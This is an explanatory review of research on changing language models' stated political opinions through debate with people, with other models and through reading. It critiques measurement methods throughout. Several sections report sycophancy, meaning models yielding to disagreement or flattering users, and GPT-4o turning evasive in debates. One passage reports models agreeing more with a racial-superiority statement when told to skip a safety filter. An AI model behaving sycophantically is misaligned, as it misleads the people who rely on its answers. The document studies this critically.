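# Changing a language model's political opinions: persuasion by people and by other models

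## What it means for a language model to change a political opinion

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about abortion, taxes and gun control, and their answers can change when someone argues with them. Researchers study this by asking a model for its view, showing it arguments from a person, another model or a written text, and then asking again. The model whose answer they try to change is the *target model*, and the person or model arguing with it is the *persuader*. The results can help show how reliable a model's political answers are and how easily someone could deliberately steer them.

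### Where the answers come from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. The result is a *base model*, which can only continue the text it receives. Given the opening of an angry op-ed, it writes more in the same tone. In *post-training*, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters prefer or that fit written guidelines. This produces an assistant with a manner, some values and some degree of willingness to take sides. The assistant also receives instructions, mainly through the *system prompt*, which is text that the company running the chatbot places before each conversation.

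Each stage of training affects a model's politics. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which training on politically slanted text shifted what models wrote. For the models people use, post-training probably matters more. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US voter survey, to the base and post-trained versions of three model families. They scored the answers on a scale built from the human responses, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Most of the base models scored near the centre, while all three post-trained versions scored close to the strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B moved 3.4 points to the left, while Llama 3.1 70B, which was already on the liberal side, moved only 1.0. Three families is a small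 sample, though all three moved in the same direction.

The companies acknowledge some of this shaping. Anthropic says that its constitution for Claude, a long document on the values it wants the model to have, directly influences Claude's behaviour through training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes one of its section headings: "Assume an objective point of view". Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's system prompt told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that the training also rewards answers the company regards as neutral.

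When a chatbot declines to say whether abortion should be legal, its refusal is weak evidence that it has no political lean, because whether it answers depends largely on how someone asks. Aldahoul and colleagues first told models to answer 92 survey questions as a US voter, then told them to answer "as an LLM" (a large language model). Under the second wording, Claude 4.6 Sonnet still gave support-or-oppose answers comparable with its earlier ones on 98% of the questions, while Phi 4 did so on 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on none. This complicates persuasion experiments, since a model that declines has no stated position to change, and agreement scales don't record a shift from declining to answering.

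### Ticking a box, talking, acting

Researchers use "opinion" to mean a model's answers to forced-choice questions, what it says in open conversation, or the actions it picks, and these can be inconsistent with one another.

A forced-choice item offers a fixed set of answers, such as support or oppose, or a number from 0 to 100. The answers are easy to compare, but the format can produce part of the result. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly changed models' answers, across tasks and in English, German and Polish. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this kind of artefact as the reason for also collecting free text, which is closer to how people use chatbots. In what may be the worst case on record, the base version of Mistral Nemo supported every item when Aldahoul and colleagues listed "Support"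 first and opposed every item when they listed "Oppose" first.

In open conversation, the same models usually don't take sides. Aldahoul and colleagues also took real political questions that Americans had typed into ChatGPT, replayed them through five newer models, and had a panel of three judge models label each reply conservative, liberal or neutral. The panel labeled 79.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies neutral, 17.6% liberal and 2.8% conservative, although the model takes a side on nearly every survey item when told to answer in one word. All five models still leaned liberal on balance, so the survey result persists in conversation to some extent. The labels are not very reliable, because the judges agreed only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and all three came from companies with a model in the comparison.

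Models' actions are the least studied. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with software tools in which each choice implied a stance, just as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. In their persuasion experiments, the models' statements and actions often changed together, but by different amounts.

A model's *stated position* is what it answers when asked for its view, measured over repeated samples, whether or not it reflects any inner conviction. Aldahoul and colleagues compare their approach to how political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from roll-call votes. They observe a pattern of expressed positions without making claims about the mind behind it. Geng and colleagues add that people's statements do not always match their beliefs either.

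### The definition of a shift

Call the question *x* and the answer *y*. A model does not hold one answer in store. It has a probability for each possible answer, written p(y | x), and each reply is a draw from that distribution. The *context*, *c*, is all the text the model has before it when it answers, including the conversation so far. Geng and colleagues define a shift as the change

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

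where ∅ stands for no accumulated context. On the left is the distribution of answers to the bare question, and on the right the distribution after, say, ten rounds of argument. Their definition of a change in behaviour has the same form, with an action *a* in place of *y*.

Persuading a model in conversation changes its input but not its *weights*, the billions of numbers fixed in training. Normally, a new conversation with an empty context brings back the old distribution of answers. The effect can last longer if the assistant has a memory feature that carries text from one session to the next, or if a developer trains a later model on the transcripts. This makes models convenient subjects, because a researcher can return the same target to the same starting point hundreds of times and try a different persuader on each run. It also means that "changing its mind" is a loose description of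 what happens.

The empty context is also something of an idealisation, because a question always has some wording and answer format, and usually follows a system prompt. A model has a different distribution of answers for each role, instruction and setting, and Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that it has no single underlying ideology for a survey to estimate. A *baseline*, the stated position before persuasion, is therefore specific to the conditions under which it was measured, and the measurement after persuasion has to keep those conditions fixed.

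### Why one answer is not a baseline

The first problem is sampling noise, the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) put each question to a model twenty times and asked for a number from −10 to 10. Across fourteen configurations of model and language, the standard deviation of the answers ranged from 0 to 2.64 points. The models then read a debate on the question. In three of the fourteen configurations, the spread between repeated answers was larger than the average shift after a fair debate, so anyone comparing a single answer from before and after could easily have mistaken noise for persuasion. These models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 generation. Newer ones may be steadier, but any shift in their answers still has to be compared with the spread between repeated answers.

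Small changes in a prompt's wording add to the noise in a model's answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues changed only the verb in the instruction ("imagine" you are a voter instead of "pretend"), agreement with the original answers averaged a kappa of about 0.77 over the 33 models that took sides often enough to compare. They interpret this as stability, which is right for a model's overall lean, but answers to single questions are less reliable. If a model's answers split evenly between support and oppose, a kappa of 0.77 means that about one answer in nine flips. Kappa ranged from 0.96 for GPT-4o to 0.47 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

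Setting the *temperature*, which controls randomness in sampling, to zero mostly hides the noise rather than removing it. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. At low temperature, answers to the same prompt varied less, but small changes to the prompt altered them more easily, and in the larger models total variability stayed roughly the same. The language of the question was among the strongest influences, often shifting answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

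Debevc and colleagues ran these tests on the Political Compass, an online quiz from 2001 that also supplied most of the early findings on chatbots' politics. It has 62 propositions, four possible answers with no neutral option, and two axes, economic and social. Studies from 2023 and 2024 repeatedly placed chatbots in its libertarian-left quadrant, but those placements are now mainly of historical interest because many came from a single prompt template and the models have since changed. The quiz also has defects of its own. Debevc and colleagues worked out its scoring by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website, and found that 18 items count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Their design reverses the order of the options and averages the results, so a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option ends up exactly in the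 centre. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre because its individual answers pointed left or right at chance rates, so its score was not evidence of moderate views. The larger models did lean libertarian-left, which supports the earlier finding for those models under a more careful test.

Newer measures use large numbers of prompts and realistic requests. IssueBench, cited in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), uses writing-assistance prompts, 2.49 million of them according to *MillStone*. Anthropic published a test of even-handedness with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune. Anthropic was grading its own model against competitors, and an even-handedness score does not show where a model falls on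 a political scale.

Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on the same scales as human political actors, using 1,221 votes in Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 survey questions. A model's placement depended heavily on which of these was used. Every model fell on the Democratic side on the survey, but the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties on the congressional votes. Some models' positions relative to the others also reversed. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models on bills and among the most conservative on the survey, while GLM 5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern.

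They also measured how consistently models took one side on each measure. For the survey, they coded every conservative answer +1 and every liberal answer −1 and took the variance, which is 0 for someone who always answers on one side and 1 for an even split. Models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). A variance of 0.60 corresponds to roughly 82 answers in 100 on one side. They coded each vote on a bill by which party's majority it matched, and each vote on a court case by which bloc of justices' majority it matched. The median model's variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases, the latter close to an even split. This may be partly because the text of a bill or a case rarely reveals which side is the conservative one. But moderate averages also hid strong positions on single issues. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare,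 immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing. A researcher who starts by assuming that a model is liberal may therefore try to persuade it of something it already says.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher asks a target model to rate its agreement with the statement "The government should raise the minimum wage" from 0 to 100. The mean over 20 samples is 62, which is the baseline. The researcher then holds 20 conversations with the model on a neutral topic, such as gardening, and repeats the question at the end of each. The mean is 60. In 20 further conversations of the same length, a persuader argues against the statement, and the mean falls to 41.

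The raw change is 62 − 41 = 21 points. Two of those points also appeared after the gardening control, so persuasion accounts for a net shift of 19. The baseline of 62 cancels in this calculation, since (62 − 41) − (62 − 60) = 60 − 41, but the researcher still needs it to know which way to push the model. Geng and colleagues, for instance, count movement as positive when it is toward the opposite side of 50 from where the model began.

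If single answers have a standard deviation of 10, each mean of 20 answers has a standard error of about 2.2, so the drift from 62 to 60 could easily be chance, but a gap of 19 could not. The mean can also mislead by hiding how the answers are distributed. An average of 41 may come from twenty answers near 41, or from nine near 0 and eleven near 75. In the second case, most of the conversations ended with the model more favourable to the statement than before.

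### Giving in and being convinced

A model's answers can shift without any argument. In one prompt variant, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter", but gave no reason to agree with it. Average agreement with a proposition about racial superiority rose by 1.32 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

The same doubt applies to the 19 points in the example. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whatever the quality of the argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as affirming a user's stated beliefs too readily, often at the expense of accuracy. On a factual question, researchers can detect sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. The minimum wage question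 has no established answer to compare with, and a model that simply gives in produces the same 41 as a model that weighs the argument and finds it good.

To continue the invented example, suppose we add another control condition of 20 conversations in which the user only repeats "I disagree", and the mean is 47. Then disagreement without reasons accounts for 13 of the 19 points of change, and the content of the arguments accounts for about 6.

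Sycophancy is hard to isolate because someone's disagreement is itself a little bit of information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual multiple-choice questions, each with a claim backing a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, which is hard to explain by a wish to please alone. Telling the model that only a private grader would see its answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98%. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions in that comparison, so a small shift can be a sign of stubbornness. It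 is not clear whether the pattern carries over to political questions.

*BASIL* (2025) proposes a standard from probability theory that does not require an answer key. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone at even odds who sees evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true should move to 75%. Moving to 95% is an overreaction, and the excess may be sycophancy. This standard works for the factual parts of a political dispute, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but Bayes' rule does not determine how far someone should move on questions of value, such as how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay.

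## People arguing politics with a model

Research on political conversations with chatbots mostly measures how much the person's opinion changes. For example, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with one of four models. On-screen cards encouraged participants to demand details, offer counterarguments and question the model's certainty, so many were in effect trying to persuade it. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants, but not the models, how much their opinions had changed.

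In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how far people and a model changed each other's opinions. They recruited 266 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had about two thirds of them debate a model that argued against their view. By the end, the model had moved towards its opponents by about a third of the rating scale, considerably further than they had moved towards it.

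### How the debates worked

The debates covered 50 topics, most of them everyday policy questions rather than the issues that divide political parties. Jiang and colleagues gathered candidates from sources including debate archives, Reddit and newspapers, then scored each from 0 to 5 for its relevance to daily life. "Should AI be used to grade student essays?" scored 5 and "Should NATO admit Ukraine?" scored 2. The topics debated included whether high schools should require community service, whether apps should be allowed to sell precise location data, and whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. People and models may behave differently on abortion or immigration, where people's views are often part of their identity and developers have more reason to train models to be careful.

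Each participant first rated their agreement with the motion from 1 to 9, gave their confidence in that rating and wrote a short explanation. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- The control group read a single statement against their view and spent at least ten minutes reflecting on it, with the option of searching the web.
- The standard group debated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for at least ten minutes and sent it at least five messages.
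- The personalised group did the same, but the model's system prompt also contained a short portrait of the participant, along with their rating, their written opinion and their confidence.

After exclusions, the groups had 83, 84 and 82 members. (These add up to 249, although the paper gives a total of 259.)

The researchers used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o that it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the motion, whichever opposed the participant. The prompt also included the line "you may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises" and instructions to be respectful and ask probing questions. Two of the researchers and a second model, GPT-4.1, read 100 of the opening arguments to check that GPT-4o had taken the assigned side, and it had in all 100.

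After the debate, the participants rated the motion again. GPT-4o, with the whole conversation in its context, also rated it from 1 to 9 and gave a written justification. Jiang and colleagues then compressed all the ratings to a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. To trace changes within a debate, they gave GPT-4.1 the finished conversation. It compared each message with the next one from the same party and labelled the later message as more favourable to the motion, less favourable or unchanged.

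### How far each side moved

The table gives average results on the five-point scale. "Change" is the distance between the first and last ratings, whatever its direction, and "gap" is the distance between the participant's rating and the model's.

| Group | People's change | Model's change | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
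| Personalised | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

The model began at one end of the scale, so it could only move towards the other. A model told to strongly disagree with a motion ended on average at about 2.2 in the standard group and 2.5 in the personalised group, still on its assigned side but much closer to neutral. Results varied a lot between conversations, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in both groups.

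Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, because the changes of 0.87 and 0.93 in the chatbot groups are hardly larger than the 0.75 in the control group. But this comparison ignores direction, since a one-point move towards the model and a one-point move away from it both count as a change of 1.

The gaps supply some of the missing information. In the control group the model stayed where it was and the gap did not shrink, so people's movements towards and away from the opposing statement must have roughly cancelled out. In the standard group the gap shrank by 1.75 points but the model moved only 1.19, so the participants must have moved at least 0.56 points towards the model. They may have moved further, because when two parties pass each other, the gap shrinks by less than the total distance they travel. The same subtraction gives at least 0.41 points for the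 personalised group. People in these two groups therefore moved towards the model by about half a point on average. Judging by the spread of the ratings, this is probably not chance in the standard group, though it is less certain in the personalised one.

The model still moved further than the person. Of the 166 debates, 89 ended with a smaller gap mainly because the model moved, 36 mainly because the person did, and 8 because both moved equally. In another 8, one side moved so far that the two exchanged positions, and in 7 of these the person moved more. The gap stayed the same or grew in the remaining 25.

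Jiang and colleagues also claim that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the people and the model, but their numbers support this only weakly. They compared each chatbot group with the control group, but didn't compare the two chatbot groups with each other. The model moved 0.29 points further in the personalised group than in the standard group. The reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.17 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. For people, the gaps suggest that personalisation may even have reduced their net movement towards the model.

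### What people said before the model moved

Jiang and colleagues also looked at what participants had written just before the model changed its stance. GPT-4.1 checked each message for ten persuasion strategies, taken from earlier research on how people persuade each other to donate to charity. The model changed its stance in its next message after 41% of the messages with a logical appeal, and after 40% of those with a personal story and the same share of those with an emotional appeal.

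These three rates are practically the same, although the paper's abstract describes personal stories as the most likely to trigger a change. The rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model shifted after messages that used none of the strategies. If that figure were also close to 40%, the strategies would have made no difference.

The strategy labels are unreliable too. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 human messages and found that 30 of the 61 labels GPT-4.1 had applied were wrong. Even with perfect labels, the strategies would be hard to separate, because people combine them. One participant, arguing that high schools should require community service, wrote that they had started volunteering only to get the hours they needed to graduate and had come to love it. This is both a personal story and a direct answer to the model's claim that a requirement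 undermines motivation. The model replied that the story showed how a requirement "can spark a passion for volunteering".

What should count as a change of stance is also debatable. Another participant said that it felt "dystopian" for companies to sell every piece of information about a person's movements. GPT-4o answered that it understood the concern and that such data collection can feel intrusive, and GPT-4.1 labelled this as a move against allowing the sales. The reply might equally have been courtesy, since someone can acknowledge a concern without changing their view. GPT-4.1's labels for the model's turns matched a human reviewer's 89% of the time, which suggests the reviewer also tended to treat such acknowledgements as a change of stance.

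Shifts became rarer on both sides as the debates went on, with few after about the twentieth turn. Their frequency fell faster for people, by 1.6 percentage points per turn compared with 1.1 for the model.

### Was it the model's opinion that moved?

On every motion, GPT-4o argued for a position that the researchers had assigned to it and never gave its own answer. The 1.2 to 1.5 points therefore measure how far people moved it from that position, not how far they would have moved its default answer.

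A model can drift from its assigned role for reasons that have little to do with the other side's arguments. Suppose that GPT-4o, without instructions, would mildly favour a community service requirement. If the system prompt tells it to strongly oppose one, a drift towards the middle may partly be a return to its default as the conversation gets longer and the instruction has less effect. If the prompt tells it to strongly support one, a shift of the same size that takes it past its default would be better evidence of persuasion. The experiment had an agreeing and a disagreeing version of the model for every topic, so researchers could make this comparison if they also measured the default answers, but Jiang and colleagues report only averages over both versions.

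The system prompt also allowed the model to change its position, and a model that follows instructions will then look for compelling points and respond to them. Rerunning the debates without that permission would show how much of the shift it caused. Another useful control would be a conversation of the same length about something unrelated, like the gardening control in the minimum wage example. GPT-4o had no conversation in the control group, so that group's zero shift doesn't measure how much an assigned stance fades over ten minutes of talk.

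The final ratings are also somewhat noisy. Jiang and colleagues had two people and GPT-4.1 judge the stance of 50 of the model's closing arguments. GPT-4o's own rating matched the majority judgment exactly in 66% of cases. Two human raters also disagreed fairly often (kappa = 0.66), so some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of placing a hedged paragraph on a five-point scale. With more than 80 debates in each group, the averages are reasonably stable, but a single rating is weak evidence of the model's stance at the end of that debate.

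### When the instruction is to hold firm

In a newer experiment, *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 452 people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. For some participants, the model had no assigned view. For others, its system prompt assigned it one side or the other and included the instruction to "maintain your stance, if tenable", nearly the opposite of the instruction in the earlier experiment. A control group of 164 people recorded their own views without talking to a model.

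Participants rated the question before and after, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Relative to the control group, those who spoke with the "not far enough" model moved 0.96 points towards its view, and those who spoke with the "too far" model moved 0.38 points towards its view. The model without an assigned view also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This suggests that GPT-4o leans that way by default, and that the "too far" role therefore went against its leaning.

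Frantzi and colleagues never had GPT-4o rate the question, so it is harder to establish whether the model held its position. Instead, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts and record how GPT-4o had argued. On a test sample, Gemini's judgments agreed with a human coder's about 92% of the time.

GPT-4o argued differently depending on which view it was assigned. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it offered new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the participant's stated reasons in 85%. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, these figures fell to 88% and 52%. It also hedged in 89% of the "too far" conversations and changed the subject to avoid a point in 55%. When it had no assigned view, it hedged in at most 66% of conversations and changed the subject in at most 27%.

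The difference between the two roles was largest among participants who disagreed with GPT-4o. In the "too far" role, GPT-4o addressed the reasons of 92% of the people who already agreed with its position but only 25% of those who didn't. In the "not far enough" role, the figures were 95% and 83%.

So when people argued against the role that was probably further from the model's default, the model mostly became evasive, which is different from conceding. Participants moved in the assigned direction, which is some evidence that the model kept arguing for its side. Frantzi and colleagues also compared the wording of successive turns, using a program that converts text into numbers so that similar passages get similar values. In the "too far" conversations, the model's wording became more like the user's towards the end. But this method measures similarity of content rather than agreement, so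 a speaker who repeats an opponent's point to rebut it would also score as more similar. The estimates for the later turns are also very uncertain.

Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that well-known and coherent arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer, in which case any speaker would struggle more with that side, regardless of its default opinion. A single topic can't rule this out. Still, if assigned positions are weaker when they conflict with a model's default, the average shift in the debates of Jiang and colleagues probably combines some roles whose positions shifted easily with others whose positions shifted little.

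### Reasons or agreeableness

In the debates of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o moved towards the side of the people it debated, whether it was assigned to support the motion or oppose it. This may be sycophancy, but a model that responded only to good arguments could do the same, because most of the motions have reasonable arguments on both sides and each participant gave the ones for their own.

The design doesn't separate the two explanations. Every participant in the chatbot groups disagreed with the model and had the chance to give reasons, and no group only repeated its disagreement. The researchers also didn't vary the quality of the arguments, for example by giving some participants a weak case to present.

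Neither the comparison of strategies nor the effect of the personalised prompt clearly shows whether the model was responding to reasons or accommodating the participant. If the model responded only to reasons, logical appeals should have worked better than emotional ones, and they didn't. But about half of the sampled strategy labels were wrong and many messages mixed strategies, so roughly equal rates would be expected under either explanation. The personalised prompt revealed the participant's stance and confidence before the debate began, so the larger shift in that group could be a sign of accommodation. But the prompt also contained the participant's written argument, which could explain the shift instead, and the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

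On a scale from 1 (not sycophantic) to 9 (very sycophantic), participants rated the standard chatbot 4.6 on average and the personalised one 4.4. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too easily persuaded by strong opinions rather than flattering participants, partly because only about half of them noticed sycophancy. This is weak evidence for that explanation, since people may not find a model overly agreeable when it agrees with them.

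Frantzi and colleagues used a broader definition of sycophancy, which included praising the user and softening disagreement until the user's view went effectively unchallenged. By that standard, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned view and in about 87% when it had one. Participants still moved towards the assigned positions. The sycophancy label was associated with how much they felt the model agreed with them and how pleasant they found the conversation, but not detectably with how much their opinions changed. A model can evidently sound accommodating while it continues to argue for its side, which is another reason to be careful with turn-by-turn labels that count a sympathetic reply as a change of position.

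### A benchmark for model persuaders

Whatever the mechanism, people moved GPT-4o by 30% to 37% of the length of the scale. They were ordinary adults who earned $3 for about fifteen minutes' work and argued about a topic they had not chosen. A large shift in a debate between two models is therefore not enough to show that models persuade models more easily than people do. To show that, model persuaders would have to argue the same motions with the same target model, under the same instruction, and move it further than people did.

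The size of the benchmark may also depend on which model is being persuaded. Both experiments used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Frantzi and colleagues chose it partly because earlier studies had found it unusually sycophantic. Newer models differed widely in how readily they followed a user on factual questions in tests by Shapira and colleagues. If models differ as much in how readily they yield to political arguments, the same participants might have moved another model much less.

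## Models arguing politics with a model

People who debated GPT-4o shifted its position by about a third of the rating scale. Reported shifts are similar or larger when a second model replaces the person, but these experiments use different measures and often ask about topics outside politics. Most of them also let the target model start from its own answer, whereas researchers assigned GPT-4o a side in the debates with people.

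### Conversation compared with reading

Geng and colleagues tested how much models' views shift when another model tries to persuade them and when they only read about a topic. For the first part, they had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B talk in pairs for up to ten rounds. In the debate condition, each model defended its initial view. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to win over the other with one of five techniques from social science: presenting facts, appealing to the target's values, pointing to social norms, telling stories that invite empathy, or citing leaders the target might admire.

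These conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models refuse as unsafe, rather than political questions. Geng and colleagues chose cases on which the models had taken opposite sides. In one dilemma, artists want to hold a loud performance in a public square before the city has processed their permits. One request asks for a guide to giving public officials presents under an invented law that allows them.

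In the reading tasks, six models said whether they supported or opposed each of 51 policies, such as stricter gun control. They then read up to 80,000 words from a conservative or progressive work and answered again. The works included *Mandate for Leadership 2025* (conservative) and *Development as Freedom* (progressive). In a research version of the task, the model searched the web for material about the work and summarised what it found.

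The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model changed its stated answer, followed by the percentage in which it changed its action on a related task.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
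| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Every model changed more of its answers in conversation than after reading, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that conversation influences political views more. The models that wrote the dilemmas were told to avoid an obviously correct answer, which probably makes answers to them easier to change than answers to a question such as abortion. Selecting cases where models disagreed may also have increased the number of changes, because a model whose answers vary from sample to sample is more likely to disagree with another model. Some of those answers would change if the model were asked again without any conversation, and the experiment has no control condition to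 measure how many.

GPT-5's high figures also depend on its opponent. Geng and colleagues gave the two proprietary models different dilemmas from the two open ones, so each model apparently argued with only one other. They suggest that Claude's frequent refusals of unsafe requests helped it convince the other model that a request was harmful. Becoming more cautious after another model raises a safety concern is quite different from changing a political opinion, such as a view on taxes.

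How many answers changed depended more on the model being persuaded than on the technique used. GPT-5 changed between 61% and 73% of its answers across the five techniques, and Claude between 15% and 29%. Only GPT-5 clearly shifted more when the persuader used a set technique, though Geng and colleagues report this as a general pattern. DeepSeek changed more answers in open debate than under any of the five techniques. The most effective technique also depended on how opinions were measured. For GPT-5, facts changed the most either-or answers, while appeals to values produced the largest shift on a scale from 0 to 100.

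On that scale, GPT-5 moved 27 to 36 points towards the other side, Claude 14 to 20 and GPT-OSS 9 to 13. People moved GPT-4o about as far as GPT-5 moved here, by 30% to 37% of the scale, though the topics and targets have little in common.

Geng and colleagues also varied the conversations from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. Most of the change in stated answers appeared in the early rounds. When the models read texts instead, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. The models initially leaned progressive on these questions, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

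It is less clear what in the texts changed the models' answers. For ten of the policies and six of the works, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each policy. Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the conservative works with 200 sentences masked. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the policy. But 200 sentences is perhaps a twentieth of an 80,000-word text, so plenty of relevant argument could have remained.

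### Whether actions move with words

For the moral dilemmas, Geng and colleagues measured actions by asking the target what it would do as the official in charge, then had GPT-5-mini judge which side the decision favoured. For the political questions, they gave the model simple software tools. In the immigration task, the model works at a border checkpoint and has to approve or deny each traveller. One model denied entry to a traveller without documents, and the judge recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls, but the model may just have been following the usual checkpoint rules.

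GPT-5 and Claude changed their actions at almost the same rate, between 37% and 44% in debate and under every technique, even though GPT-5 changed its stated answers more than twice as often. An unstable measure could produce this pattern, because random changes would occur at a similar rate whatever the persuader did. But Geng and colleagues found that actions changed substantially more as conversations grew longer, which random variation alone would not explain. The conversations therefore probably caused some of the changes in actions, but the share is unknown without a control.

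### A model reads a debate between its copies

In a 2024 experiment by Rennard and colleagues, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a statement. A third copy, which did not take part, rated the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. In each four-turn debate, the first speaker opened, the second opened and rebutted, and then each gave a closing rebuttal. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass, but some were misinformation or nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

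Across the fourteen combinations of model and language, the average shift after a fair debate ranged from 0.3 to 8.8 points, with a median of about 1.9. Rennard and colleagues also staged lopsided debates, in which they told the copy defending the target's original view to argue badly and stammer. These moved the target further than the fair debates in nine of the fourteen combinations. This is some evidence that the targets responded to the quality of the arguments, though they may have responded to the stammering instead.

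The Qwen models and GPT-4 shifted their positions least, and the Llama and Mistral models shifted more. Positions on sexuality and morality shifted less than positions on economics. Rennard and colleagues treat a small shift as a sign of strong bias, but a model could also keep its position because the debate contained nothing new to it.

Twenty people also read debates on 16 of the statements. On most topics they changed their ratings less than the models did, and none of them changed their rating on abortion by even one point. They were easier to persuade on misinformation and nonsense. A model wrote all the debates, so the results compare people and models only as readers, not as persuaders.

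### Every model against every other

When only two models argue, a change of opinion could mean that the persuader is skilled or that the target is easily persuaded. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) therefore had each main model argue with several others, both as persuader and as target. The main models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, and Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were additional persuaders in the short conversations. The 961 subjective claims came from debate platforms and an earlier persuasion study, and about a third concerned government and public policy. Another 817 claims were wrong answers to factual questions, such as "Canada is a part of the UK".

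The target was told to be reasonable about accepting or rejecting the claim. It first gave its view and a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then argued for the claim, whatever its own position. It could send one message in the single-turn version and up to four in the multi-turn version, and the target replied to each. Finally, the researchers repeated the claim and asked the target for its decision. For a given claim, every persuader received the same opening message and score from the target, which makes the comparison between persuaders fairer.

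Bozdag and colleagues measured the shift as a share of the distance the target could still travel. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the shift is

(s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) when the score rises, and (s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) when it falls.

A target that goes from 2 to 4 has covered two of the three available points and scores 0.67. One that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, the same as one that goes from 1 to 5, so the measure gives as much credit for strengthening a view as for reversing it. Because most of the models' starting scores were 2 or 4, a good part of the measured persuasion may come from models that already agreed with a claim and then agreed more strongly. The persuader also never argues against a claim, so a general drift towards agreement would look like persuasion.

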